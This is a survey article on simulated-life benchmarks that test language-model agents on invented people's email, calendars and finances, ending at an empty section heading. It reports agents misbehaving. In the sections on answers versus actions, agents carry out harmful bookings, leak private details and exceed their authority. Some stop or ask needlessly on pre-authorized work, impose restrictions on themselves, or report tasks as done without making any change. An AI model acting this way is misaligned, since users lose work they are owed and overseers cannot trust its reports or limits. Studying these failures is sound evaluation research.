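# Simulated-life benchmarks for language-model agents

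## What a simulated-life benchmark is and where it came from

A simulated-life benchmark tests an AI agent in an artificial version of someone's daily life. The agent gets access to an invented person's email, calendar, bank account and shopping apps, along with an errand or an ongoing responsibility, and the testers grade what it does. Researchers build these tests because trying an unproven agent on a real person's money and appointments is risky and almost impossible to repeat under the same conditions.

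Although these benchmarks are similar, the field has no settled name for what they test. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "long-term personal assistants", *VibeLifeBench* (Xiaohongshu Dots Studio and Evolvent AI, 2026) uses "life agents", and *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) uses "life-serving" applications.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed grading method, used to compare systems. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle as observing, deciding and acting. A language model only produces text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to a program, such as "create calendar event" with a title, date and time. The program carries out the request and returns a result or an error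 message. The harness is the software through which the model reads files, calls tools and keeps notes. The same model can run in several harnesses, and anyone who picks an assistant also picks its harness, so *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models across five harnesses.

The agent works in a simulated world made up of mock apps, records and people, with rules for how they change. The state of that world is everything recorded in it at one moment, including unread messages and bank balances. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the opening request until the agent stops or hits a limit.

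### One answer or a chain of actions

Many tests of language models consist of separate questions. The tester gives the model a prompt $x$ and scores its answer $y$ only by comparing it with a reference answer $y^*$. A wrong answer to one question does not change the next. One such question is "When did I pay my car insurance?", which *TimelineQA* (Tan, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists among those that people might use a digital record of their lives to answer.

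Suppose the user asks an agent to renew the car insurance before it lapses. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a renewal notice. The price has gone up, so it looks up last year's payment in the bank records, asks the user whether the new price is acceptable, pays, and puts next year's renewal date in the calendar. The payment lowers the bank balance and renews the policy, and both changes appear in any later check of the bank's or insurer's records. Mistakes persist too, so if the agent pays the wrong insurer, the rest of the run continues from that state.

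The Meituan LongCat Team's notation makes the contrast exact. Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $o_0$ the first observation, typically the user's request and the list of available tools. At step $t$ the agent draws an action from a distribution that depends on everything it has received and done so far:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The world moves from $s_{t-1}$ to $s_t$, the agent receives a new observation $o_t$, and the loop repeats. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action. A run of $T$ steps produces a trajectory $(s_0, a_1, s_1, \dots, a_T, s_T)$, which the grader scores between 0 and 1. The benchmark therefore tests a whole sequence of actions and states instead of one answer.

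*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines agents and their environments in nearly the same way, as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only what its tools return, not the state itself. For example, the renewal notice is in the mailbox, and visible to the grader, even if the agent never opens it.

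Grading can happen at the end of a task or during it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced, whereas *VibeLifeBench* also checks actions when they fall due. Length does not reliably distinguish these benchmarks from single-prompt tests. A hard mathematics question may take a model many pages of reasoning, but it is still one prompt and one answer, because nothing outside the page changes.

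### Which tests belong

A test is a simulated-life benchmark if it is about a person's everyday affairs, the agent can change the world it works in, and the goals take several steps that depend on one another. In the insurance errand, for example, the agent cannot pay for the renewal until it has found the policy. Ten unrelated lookups in a row would not qualify, because each is a separate short task. These conditions are more useful for borderline cases than for clear ones like the insurance errand.

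*TimelineQA* tests a system with questions about a synthetic diary. Tan and colleagues wrote a generator that invents a person, with a birth date, schooling, jobs and family, and then fills that person's life with episodes on five time scales, from marriages down to meals. The generator also keeps the episodes consistent, so that nobody has an annual dental check-up while travelling. Some questions take several steps of reasoning. To find out how often someone went to the dentist this year, for example, a system has to find all the visits and count them. But *TimelineQA* is not a simulated-life benchmark, because the system's answers don't change the diary. A newer test of the same type, *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (2026), includes a synthetic record a year long. It criticizes the usual practice of giving a system the complete record before it answers anything,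 since later entries then leak into answers about earlier moments. This test takes account of time, but the system still only answers questions.

Only their subject separates office simulations from simulated-life benchmarks. *EmailBench* (2026) provides a synthetic company mailbox, modelled on the Enron emails, with linked calendar, contact and task records and 206 scenarios. To schedule a meeting from an email thread, an agent may have to find the messages, identify the participants, check when they are free and create the event. Arranging a family dinner involves the same steps, but the affairs are personal, so the agent needs to know about somebody's allergies and budget rather than company procedure. The boundary is blurry in practice. Koc and colleagues classify OfficeBench, a set of 300 office tasks, as professional work but also credit it with personal-use tasks. *τ-bench* is hard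 to place for a different reason, because its agent works for a shop or an airline under the company's written policy, and the everyday problem belongs to the customer. It is more clearly part of the history of simulated-life benchmarks than an example of one.

Benchmarks that set errands on live websites are the hardest to classify. Koc and colleagues describe ClawBench as setting 153 everyday tasks on 144 live sites. Such a benchmark can meet all three conditions if they are read literally. Its tasks come from everyday life, and an agent can change things on the sites, for example by placing a real order. But it is not a simulation, because the testers cannot reset a shop's stock or open its database to see what the agent changed. Live sites offer realism that a mock shop can only approximate, but two agents tested a month apart may meet different sites. Li and colleagues give this lack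 of repeatability, along with cost, safety and privacy, as a reason for building artificial environments. The condition about a changeable world should therefore also require that the testers can set the world's starting state and read its end state.

Finally, *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) simulated a small town of 25 characters run by a language model, who cook breakfast, go to work and gossip. A user gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and over two days of game time the characters spread invitations and turned up together at the right hour. The simulation covered everyday life in a changing world, and the party required steps that depended on earlier ones. But the agents weren't assisting anyone, and the researchers graded them on believability, interviewing them to see whether they stayed in role, remembered and planned. That standard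 doesn't suit an assistant, because a character who forgets the party may still be believable, even though forgetting it would be a failure in an assistant.

### From household robots to personal agents

The oldest line of simulated-life benchmarks comes from robotics. Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018), in *VirtualHome*, wanted machines to carry out household chores, and they credit the computer game *The Sims* as their inspiration. The game's code was not public, so they built their own three-dimensional household simulator. Crowd workers described chores in ordinary language and then translated the descriptions into programs of small actions. "Watch television" became "walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit, watch." The translation was necessary because people leave out whatever seems obvious to them, such as picking up the remote control. When five workers rated each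 of 100 finished programs for completeness, 28% of the programs still lacked minor steps and 8% lacked crucial ones. The newest benchmarks include the same gap between what people say and what a job requires, in the form of unstated requirements, which the user does not spell out but which the records or common sense impose.

*VirtualHome* provided a simulated household to act in but left learning inside it to later work. *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) turned the household into a full benchmark. The agent sees a room through its own camera, receives an instruction such as to rinse a mug and put it in the coffee maker, and has to produce the whole sequence of movements and manipulations. Some actions are irreversible. If the task is to clean an apple and put it in the refrigerator, and the agent slices the only apple in the kitchen, it can no longer complete the task. These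 simulated households already met the formal requirements for a changeable state and dependent steps, but their tasks were limited to chores, with no correspondence, deadlines or other people to consult.

Simulated people arrived with large language models. *Generative Agents* showed in 2023 that a model with a written memory, periodic reflection on it, and a daily plan could keep a character coherent over a couple of simulated days. Much of the later work increased the number of agents, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces that growth from the 25-agent town in *Generative Agents* to societies of a million. Yao and colleagues observed in 2024 that earlier projects had used simulated people to show how realistic the simulation was, not to measure whether an agent is reliable. Benchmark builders began using simulated people to test agents, as in *τ-bench*, where a language model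 plays a customer and the agent serving that customer is tested.

AppWorld, from the same year, simulates a phone instead of a kitchen. Its agents write code to use nine simulated everyday apps, and they also fail if they change something they weren't asked to change. In both tests, nothing happens in the simulation until the agent acts. In Gaia2, the simulated phone receives messages and other events while the agent is still working. Gaia2 first appeared in *ARE* (2025) and then in its own paper, *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). *VitaBench*, also from September 2025, still uses requests made in conversation but has a more complex simulated world, with 66 tools for food delivery, local shops and restaurants, and travel.

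Then the agents reached the public. In November 2025 the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published a weekend project called Clawdbot, which took orders by text message and managed calendars, sorted email and browsed the web. O'Reilly recounts that by late January it had gained 25,000 stars in a single day on GitHub, where programmers share code and bookmark projects with stars. It later passed to a foundation under the name OpenClaw. Willison (2026) put the total at 196,000 stars in mid-February, less than three months after the first line of code was posted. OpenClaw still appealed mostly to people at ease with software, while Meta's Muse was meant for everyone else. *Introducing Muse* (2026), dated 8 September, presents it as a personal agent that acts proactively on people's goals. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive told analysts on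 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts. Shopping was the most common use, according to Koc and colleagues, and users often connected their email and calendars.

Benchmarks multiplied along with these products. Zhang and colleagues compare their own test with nine others, seven of which date from 2026. At least eight recent benchmarks have "Claw" in their names, presumably after OpenClaw. The products don't account for all of this growth, since Gaia2 and *VitaBench* came before either of them, but Koc and colleagues open their case for *ShellBench* by citing the spread of such assistants. *ShellBench* draws its tasks from more than 10 million real requests. *VibeLifeBench* and *OptionWorld* instead stretch the task over weeks of simulated time.

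| Benchmark | Date | Kind of world | Number of tasks | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | 2018 | 3D household | 2,821 activity programs | 11.6 steps on average |
| ALFRED | 2019 | 3D household | 25,743 instructions | 50 steps on average |
| AppWorld | 2024 | nine everyday apps | 750 | one request |
| τ-bench | 2024 | shop and airline customer service | 165 | about 30–50 turns |
| Gaia2 | 2025 | phone with 12 apps | 1,120 | at most 200 steps |
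| VitaBench | 2025 | delivery, local services, travel | 400 | about 50–100 turns |
| VibeLifeBench | 2026 | 22 mock services | 200 | median 29 simulated days |
| OptionWorld | 2026 | eight daily-life worlds | 192 targets | 60 simulated days |
| ShellBench | 2026 | personal files and apps | 100 | one request |

The units in the last column cannot be converted into one another. A step is one action by the agent, a turn is one round of interaction (the turn counts are the Meituan LongCat Team's estimates), and a simulated day contains as much as the designers put into it. In *VibeLifeBench*, a stage is a checkpoint at which the agent must act or the grader inspects the world. A single stage can cover a quiet fortnight, and one busy departure day can span several stages. Task counts are also hard to compare, because several tasks can share one demonstration or world. *ALFRED*'s instructions describe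 only 8,055 different demonstrations, and the 192 targets in *OptionWorld*, each a separate matter for the agent to discover and deal with, share eight worlds.

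## What these benchmarks test that a single question cannot

Suppose a woman's father has a prescription that someone must collect from the pharmacy before it closes on Thursday. A tester can turn this errand into a question by giving the model the pharmacy's web page and asking, "When does the pharmacy close on Thursday?" The page lists 6 p.m., and the test ends when the model answers "6 p.m."

The same errand can be a task in a simulated week. On Monday the woman writes to her agent, "Please make sure Dad's prescription gets picked up on Thursday before the pharmacy closes," and doesn't mention it again. The agent can use her email and calendar, look at the pharmacy's page and message her family. It can't go to the pharmacy, so it has to find a person who will. Other errands come in on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday evening the tester checks the simulated pharmacy's records to see whether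 anyone collected the medicine.

The closing time still matters in this version, but it is one fact among many. Seven abilities come into play that the question leaves untouched:

| Ability | Meaning | In the simulated week |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with lasting effects | Making changes that all later steps start from | The agent asks the woman's brother to go, and he rearranges his afternoon. Asking a cousin as well would now waste somebody's trip. |
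| Keeping track of unfinished work | Carrying a commitment through days of other activity | The brother has not replied by Tuesday night, so the errand is still open on Wednesday. |
| Noticing what nobody announced | Finding a change, or a missing event, that no message reports | On Wednesday the closing time on the pharmacy's page changes to 4 p.m. |
| Acting in time, or rightly doing nothing | Acting while it still helps, and holding back when no action is due | A reminder at 5 p.m. on Thursday is useless. If the brother went at noon, any reminder is a nuisance. |
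| Finding unstated requirements | Meeting conditions that the request leaves out | The pharmacy hands medicine to a relative only if the relative brings the patient's identity card. |
| Staying within permission | Doing what the user has authorized and asking about the rest | The agent may message the family, but it needs approval before it pays a courier. |
| Finishing | Reaching the result the user wanted | The brother's "OK, will do" leaves the errand open until the medicine is out of the pharmacy. |

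### What the wording of a question supplies

A tester could write one question for each row of the table, such as "The pharmacy now closes at four on Thursday. What should you do?" That question is easy for a capable model because it contains the news, presents it as relevant, and arrives when a response is due. According to *DolphinBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent memory, the wording of a question signals what to retrieve, while a task that calls for action removes that signal, so the agent has to "know to remember". *MemoryArena* (2026) replaced recall questions with tasks spread over several sessions, in which later work depends on earlier work. The best memory methods had low success rates on these tasks.

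Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. They measure it in people with Virtual Week, a board game in which players go through imaginary days while keeping errands in mind. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts the game into a seven-day text simulation for agents. At each of 80 steps, the agent chooses an ordinary activity, such as pouring coffee, and decides whether any errand is due. Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups, some with a written to-do list or periodic reminders to check for news. The best setup completed, on average, half of the errands that came up on one day and were due on a later one. No setup scored above 47.2% on errands whose details had changed since the first instruction.

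Agents did much worse when they had to notice something they weren't told about. *PM-Bench* has 11 channels, such as email and a clock, whose contents stay hidden until the agent looks. The best setup completed only 16.7% of the errands that depended on a channel other than the clock. A setup that divided the monitoring among several agents made 1,661 checks across the eight models, compared with 106 for the plain agent, but completed only 5.0% of these errands. *VibeLifeBench* builds silent changes into its tasks, meaning changes to the simulated world that the agent gets no message about. A single question cannot test whether an agent notices a silent change, because the question would have to mention it.

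An agent could catch every due errand by acting constantly, so Liu and Gabriel also count false alarms. Let $TP$ be the number of errands the agent carries out when they are due, $FP$ the number of actions it takes when they are not due, and $FN$ the number of due errands it misses. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

For example, an agent that completes six of ten errands with no false alarms scores $12/16 = 0.75$. One that completes eight of ten but also acts wrongly 12 times scores $16/30 \approx 0.53$. The best setup, which let the agent decide whether to receive periodic reminders, averaged 65.1% over the eight models and reached 79.1% with GPT-5.4. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes helped agents find more hidden cues, but false alarms rose from 178 to 489 and the average score fell to 57.8%. GPT-5.4 is a generation behind OpenAI's current models, so these scores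 are probably out of date. Any such task still involves a trade-off between misses and false alarms, which a single question does not create because it always calls for an answer.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) more directly tests whether agents hold back when they should. In each of its 263 pairs of tasks, the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to hold back appears only after the agent has started using its tools, so describing the situation in advance would remove the difficulty.

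### Right answers, wrong actions

Several studies have both asked a model what it would do and observed what it does in a simulation, and the results often differ. If answers predicted actions, testers could skip the simulation, and the arguments above would matter less.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice unstated requirements. In one task, the agent receives an email asking it to book a spa session for a client named Mei. The session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C. According to her client record, on another page, Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming on its own, and no page mentions the conflict. Each of the 600 scenarios has a harmless version, in this case with the tub at 32 °C, so an agent cannot do well by refusing everything.

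General-purpose models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned before acting, even though they had almost always opened the page that contained the decisive fact. When the user's request stated the danger in one sentence, they did so in 1.1% to 22.0% of runs. Zhou and colleagues also showed some of these models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning switched on, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful cases and only 9–15% of the harmless ones, so a question-and-answer test would have rated them as careful. Yet when they worked through the tasks themselves, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, and in more than four-fifths of those cases they had answered "stop" to the question.

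The models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. But three of the five configurations completed only 24.2% to 65.5% of the harmless versions of the tasks, some because they stopped and others because they ran out of steps. A tester who counted only harmful actions would miss these incomplete tasks, since an agent can avoid bad bookings by making no bookings at all.

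*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found a similar gap in asking for permission. Ten models first judged proposed actions, such as moving a file to the trash or deleting it permanently, by choosing whether to act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. They then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. Every model asked the user less often when acting than when judging, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Pochampally acknowledges that the two settings differed in several ways. In the tool version, the model had to work out the action for itself and the prompt didn't mention permission, so the experiment can't identify the cause of the drop. But a question about permission almost inevitably mentions permission, so part of the difference comes from the question format itself.

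Still, each model called the tool more often in scenarios where it judged acting acceptable, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. This pattern did not hold across models, so the judgments would not help someone choose the assistant that checks first. The gap between judgment and action also seems to depend on ambiguity. When a written rule settled the matter, the three models that Pochampally tested decided correctly at least 97% of the time.

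Agents also exceed their instructions outside the laboratory. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) builds a benchmark from 44 real cases of this. According to Pochampally, agents went beyond their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of the benchmark's runs.

Earlier work had already found differences between how models answer and how they act. In *PrivacyLens* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet correctly answered almost every question about whether it was appropriate to share a private detail, but leaked such details in 27% and 39% of cases when they acted as agents. The difference also appears in very simple worlds. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three moves in which a small open model in a text maze correctly reported a wall ahead and walked into it anyway.

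Completing a task is also a separate ability from knowing that it needs doing. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) hid 120 tasks in the mail, chats and documents of a simulated company and scored finding and completing them separately. The same distinction applies to personal affairs. GPT-6.1 Sol found 98.9% of the tasks, the most of 17 models, but came seventh overall because in 41% of its attempts it stopped to ask or reported that it was blocked, although the testers had authorized every change in advance. GPT-5.4 mini reported the work done in 27.5% of its attempts without having made any change that counted. Chen and colleagues could detect this because they compared the workspace before and after each attempt instead of relying on the agent's report.

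### Sixty days without a task list

Zhang and colleagues followed personal matters over a much longer period and recorded where each one stalled. Their benchmark, *OptionWorld*, has eight worlds, each covering 60 simulated days in the life of one person or household, such as a retired tenant living alone, a caregiver returning to work or the owner of a neighborhood food business. Each world contains 24 hidden targets, such as a premium that the insurer lists as unpaid although the bank has a receipt. The agent gets only a general instruction to look after the user's affairs. Six systems went through each world three times, for a total of $6 \times 3 \times 8 \times 24 = 3{,}456$ target instances.

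Each morning the agent receives the day's events, a list of records it could open, replies to its earlier requests and the notes it has saved. It can open and compare records, contact people, ask the user for approval and carry out approved actions. A world releases 68 to 71 records over the 60 days, but the agent can open only 46 of them, at most two a day. Comparing two records also reveals their contents, and comparisons have a separate limit.

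The eight worlds are hand-written and all use the same six types of problem, such as two records that conflict or an expected event that never happens. The success rates are therefore better evidence of how agents perform in these worlds than in daily life. The tasks can be solved one at a time. Five of the systems failed 24 of the 192 targets in all 15 attempts, but Zhang and colleagues confirmed with guided checks that each of those targets could be resolved. They did not show that an agent could complete all the targets together within its allowances.

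For each target, the agent earns up to six yes-or-no marks:

1. Source access ($O$): it opened at least one relevant source or record.
2. Risk hypothesis ($H$): it identified the specific problem.
3. Grounded discovery ($G$): it had already obtained the evidence needed to support that judgment.
4. Timely grounded discovery ($T$): it made the supported judgment while there was still time to respond.
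5. Intervention delivered ($I$): it took an outside action that met the target's conditions on evidence, timing and permission, and the recipient or system accepted it.
6. Confirmed outcome ($Y$): later feedback on that action confirmed that the problem was solved or that the user still had a choice she would otherwise have lost.

One of DeepSeek's runs earns all six marks. A freelancer's receipt is for a commercial software plan, but the software's console shows a personal plan. On day 7 the agent opens the receipt and earns $O$. On day 8 it opens the console record, identifies the conflict, and sends the licensing desk a correction request that cites both records. The request falls within the response period of days 8 to 16, so the agent earns $H$, $G$, $T$ and $I$. The desk returns the request on day 9 because a case reference is missing. The agent supplies the reference on day 10, and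 on day 11 the desk confirms the matter is resolved, which earns $Y$. If the agent had stopped after its first request, it would still have earned the other five marks, but the problem would not have been solved.

The last five marks are nested:

$$H \ge G \ge T \ge I \ge Y,$$

where each letter is 1 if the agent earned the mark and 0 otherwise. An agent cannot have evidence for a problem it has not identified, its judgment counts as timely only if it has that evidence, and an action counts only if it rests on such a judgment. Feedback earns the final mark only if it concerns an action that already qualified. Source access stands outside the chain because an agent can learn of a problem from the day's events without opening a record, as happened in four instances. Nesting makes the marks useful for diagnosis, since the drop between two neighboring rates is the share of targets lost at that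 step.

Scoring a run requires deciding whether a note such as "the two plans don't match" counts as identifying the problem. Two LLM judges (language models that decide whether a run meets a criterion) read each record without knowing which system had produced it. Human reviewers also examined all 144 passes through a world. In a batch of 33 passes, the two judges agreed on 99% of decisions about $H$ and 92% of decisions about whether an action qualified. Unresolved marks earn no credit, and there are enough of them to affect the score levels. If every failure with any unresolved mark counted as a success, Qwen's total would rise from 206 of 576 targets to 369.

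### Where the targets were lost

The table gives the share of targets for which each system earned each mark, averaged over three runs.

| System | $O$ | $H$ | $G$ | $T$ | $I$ | $Y$ (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, in Codex | 85.1% | 80.7% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 68.6% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.5% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 78.1% | 57.1% | 48.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.9% | 60.2% | 55.0% | 54.9% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
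| Qwen3.8 Max | 81.4% | 63.0% | 54.7% | 54.3% | 40.8% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 56.2% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% | 50.2% | 28.0% | 23.6% |

Gemini's biggest drop came early, between opening a relevant source (87.5% of targets) and identifying the problem (56.2%). Grok was slightly better than Gemini at making a supported judgment in time, but failed to act on 128 of its 289 timely judgments. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek discovered almost the same share of problems in time, but Astra solved many more. On 275 targets where both made clear, timely judgments, Astra succeeded on 262 and DeepSeek on 207.

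Astra also ran in a different harness, OpenAI's Codex, while the other five systems shared a program that started a new conversation every day and passed on saved notes, monitoring conditions and feedback. Astra's lead is therefore a result of the model and harness together, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the same model with both setups. Comparisons among the other five are fairer, though DeepSeek's success rate ranged from 33.3% to 56.8% over its three runs.

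Agents failed on 2,096 of the 3,456 target instances. In 1,038 of these failures (49.5%), the agent had obtained all the facts labeled primary before the deadline. More searching would not have been enough in those cases, and the agent might well have answered a question about the facts correctly.

An agent can also read a fact and then lose it between days, so Zhang and colleagues ran a stricter check on the five systems with the shared setup. For the runs with saved model inputs, they examined the last input within the period for action. In 460 of 1,295 failures (35.5%), the primary facts were still in that input.

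The limits on attention explain part of the other half. All five of these systems had used up their 46 inspections by day 39. For problems that first became detectable after day 40, four of the five lacked the primary facts in 97% of their failures. But Zhang and colleagues reviewed 80 failures and found 35 with missing facts, and in 15 of those an unused comparison would have returned the facts five to ten days before the deadline.

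The researchers set aside 160 failures that came only from normal limits, such as a used-up allowance, and gave each of the other 1,936 one main cause. Language models proposed the labels, and human reviewers checked every one against the original run.

| Main cause | Share of 1,936 failures |
|---|---|
| Facts not found, not combined or not kept | 30.2% |
| Available action not taken, or a failed approach not changed | 21.3% |
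| Restriction that the agent imposed on itself | 18.9% |
| Wrong or outdated idea of how the matter stood | 6.4% |
| Error in carrying out an action | 2.0% |
| Too little evidence to say | 21.3% |

In one case from the food business, Gemini noticed that an inspection overlapped with a pickup and tried to ask about it on day 10, when the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the people involved could be reached and the deadline was still a week away, but the agent never asked again. The equivalent in the pharmacy example would be an agent that finds the brother's phone switched off on Tuesday and never tries him again.

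Self-imposed restrictions look more like diligence. On day 19, a program rejected Qwen's request for a rent review because the evidence did not match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to retry once a "companion entry" appeared. On day 24, it reported that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived, although the rejection had never required one. Qwen's memory worked in that it preserved the note for five days, but Qwen kept waiting because of that note.

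The number of tool calls an agent makes is a poor sign of its progress. Qwen made 12,553 calls and solved 206 targets, while Claude Fable made 8,049 calls and solved 208. Over 40% of Qwen's additional calls only reported risks or registered something to watch.

Acceptance and outcome need separate marks because an accepted action can leave the problem unsolved. In one world, a letter granting a hardship pause conflicts with a bank's plan to collect the full mortgage payment. In each of two runs, DeepSeek consulted both parties and carried out an approved action. It resolved the conflict in one run by asking the responsible office to apply the pause. In the other, it treated the letter as settling the matter and proposed to pause the payment itself, which did not resolve the conflict.

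### Three attempts to restart stalled tasks

Zhang and colleagues returned to saved moments in the simulations and tried three kinds of help, because classifying failures doesn't show what would have prevented them.

The researchers first examined three points where Gemini lacked facts it could have found through a permitted comparison. At one, a buyout counted a single campaign although a ledger listed three renewals. At the other two, from separate runs, a college granted 400 training hours although the certification rules recognized 720 with a supervisor's proof. The researchers continued each situation three times with no help and three times with the missing facts added, but without advice about what to do. At two points, Gemini succeeded in none of the three attempts without the facts and in all three with them. At the third, the attempts with added facts produced one failure and two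 outcomes that the reviewers could not settle. Missing information was therefore the obstacle in at least some cases.

Reminders were less effective. At two points where the agent already had the facts and a permitted next step, a general reminder to review unfinished work led to no qualifying action in six continuations. A more specific reminder, which mentioned following up, retrying and trying another approach, led to one such action in three attempts at each point. Only one of those two actions solved its target. In the other case, Gemini's overlapping inspection and pickup, the agent asked its question on day 22, the last permitted day, and didn't carry out the solution until day 27. These results show that a reminder can restart work and that the restart may come too late, but there were too few attempts to show much about how often either happens.

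The third experiment was about permission and had many more trials. At six points, another model, Qwen3-Max, received a note that wrongly ruled out contacting anyone. The real rules allowed inquiries and prohibited only commitments. When the false note came after the records, the model made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials. It inquired in 8 of 60 when the note was reworded without changing its meaning, and in all 60 when the note was corrected. The order of information also mattered. When the false note came first, followed by the records and an explicit statement that a temporary wait was over, the model inquired in 51 of 60 trials.

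Correcting the note did not lead the model to ignore real bans on contact. In 360 further trials with such a ban, it never tried to contact anyone about the matter. Because the researchers planted the false notes, the experiment shows how strongly such a note can block permitted action, but not how often agents write such notes themselves.

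## Building the simulated world and its records

Zhang and colleagues wrote the eight worlds of *OptionWorld* by hand, with about 70 records in each. A real mailbox can hold thousands of messages, so builders who want a world of realistic size have to generate most of it. With either method, builders choose the apps, define each app's data and tools, and create the seed data, which are the records that exist before the agent starts. They then plant misleading records, check for unintended contradictions, and save the result so that every agent starts from the same point.

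### Apps, data and tools

The choice of apps depends on what people ask assistants to do and limits the tasks a benchmark can include. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MyPCBench*, read 2,749 anonymized and paraphrased requests from the online community around OpenClaw. They built a simulated Linux desktop with 17 web apps, including imitations of a bank, an airline and a food-delivery service. They dropped requests that needed any other app and those that no simulated computer could fulfill, such as "call my mom."

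Each app needs data, usually in database tables, and tools for reading and changing it. A tool can be very simple. In *Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark of 200 assistant tasks, the tool for reading a support ticket takes a ticket number, searches a list and returns the matching ticket or an error message. Tools that change something need more care, because a change in one app often has to appear in another. When an agent orders food in *MyPCBench*, the order also adds a charge to the bank account and a confirmation to the mailbox.

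The pharmacy example needs email, messages, a calendar, notes, contacts and the pharmacy's web page. It also needs a courier app that accepts payment without asking for approval. If the app blocked unapproved payments, the test could not show whether the agent stays within its permissions. The pharmacy also needs an internal record that the agent can neither see nor edit, showing whether anyone has collected the medicine.

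### Code or a language model behind the tools

In most simulated-life benchmarks, ordinary code answers the agent's tool calls by looking up or changing a record. Li and colleagues call such worlds symbolic and contrast them with neural worlds, in which a trained model generates the response. Code can give the same answer to the same call every time, and the tester can inspect the database afterwards. But every app, tool and link between apps needs its own program. Coding agents have reduced this work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the 17 apps in *MyPCBench*, though the researchers still checked them by hand.

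Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, used a language model instead of code. Their 100 scenarios come from working life, such as emergency wards and customs offices, where testers rarely have access to the real systems. The model receives a configuration $c$ with four parts: rules for how the environment behaves, a list of tools, a starting state, and notes on what the state means, for example that the number of free rooms falls after each booking. At every step it produces

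$$(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) = f_\theta(s_t, a_t; c),$$

where $s_t$, $a_t$ and $o_{t+1}$ are again the state, the agent's action and the response, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. A coded world has the same form, but here no database holds $s_t$. The model has to work out the current state from its configuration and the conversation so far.

A new domain or fault then needs only a description. Hu and colleagues added a rule that made the simulator sometimes return incomplete data without an error message, and the average completion rate of nine agents fell from 67.5% to 53.4%. With visible errors, such as timeouts, the rate fell only to 62.6%.

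The results depend heavily on which model simulates the world. Eight agents attempted the same 382 tasks under three simulators. On average, they completed 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was the best of the eight agents. The rankings were steadier, with 24 of the 28 pairs of agents in the same order under Gemini and Qwen. The comparison favors Gemini because the researchers generated the tasks with it and kept only those that agents could solve in its simulation.

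Hu and colleagues blame GPT-5.2's low figure on faulty simulation and describe three cases, but none of them is clear-cut:

- In an emergency ward, GPT-5.2 invented two empty rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them. The agent's instructions, however, told it to use the room that another patient had just left.
- At a support desk, the right specialist was missing from a staff list. But the published log shows that the agent had asked for staff of tier 3 or above, and the specialist was tier 2.
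- In a shop, the simulator refused a return because the 30-day window had passed. The researchers call this an invented rule, yet the order record listed a 30-day window and a delivery date in 2023, and the simulator took the year to be 2026.

A tester could find out what went wrong in a coded world by repeating the call and inspecting the database, but would have only a transcript to interpret if a language model ran the world.

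Training a model to simulate environments helps somewhat. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained two models on more than 10 million recorded interactions with command lines, websites, phones and other environments. Each model was tested on predicting an environment's response from the true history of an interaction and the agent's next action. An LLM judge compared the prediction with the real response for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger model scored 58.7 out of 100, slightly above GPT-5.4 at 58.3 and four points above its base model without this training. On web search it scored only 37.8, and factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities. A benchmark run would be harder, because the simulator would have to continue from its own earlier mistakes instead of a true history.

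Factual accuracy matters less in an invented world because many of its facts have no real counterpart, but the world must stay consistent. A bank balance, for example, must not change unless something changes it. Code is therefore safer than a language model for running the simulation when a test grades what an agent did to someone's accounts. A language model can write the parts that are only text, such as a relative's reply, and *MyPCBench* has an optional setting for this.

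### Writing a life into the apps

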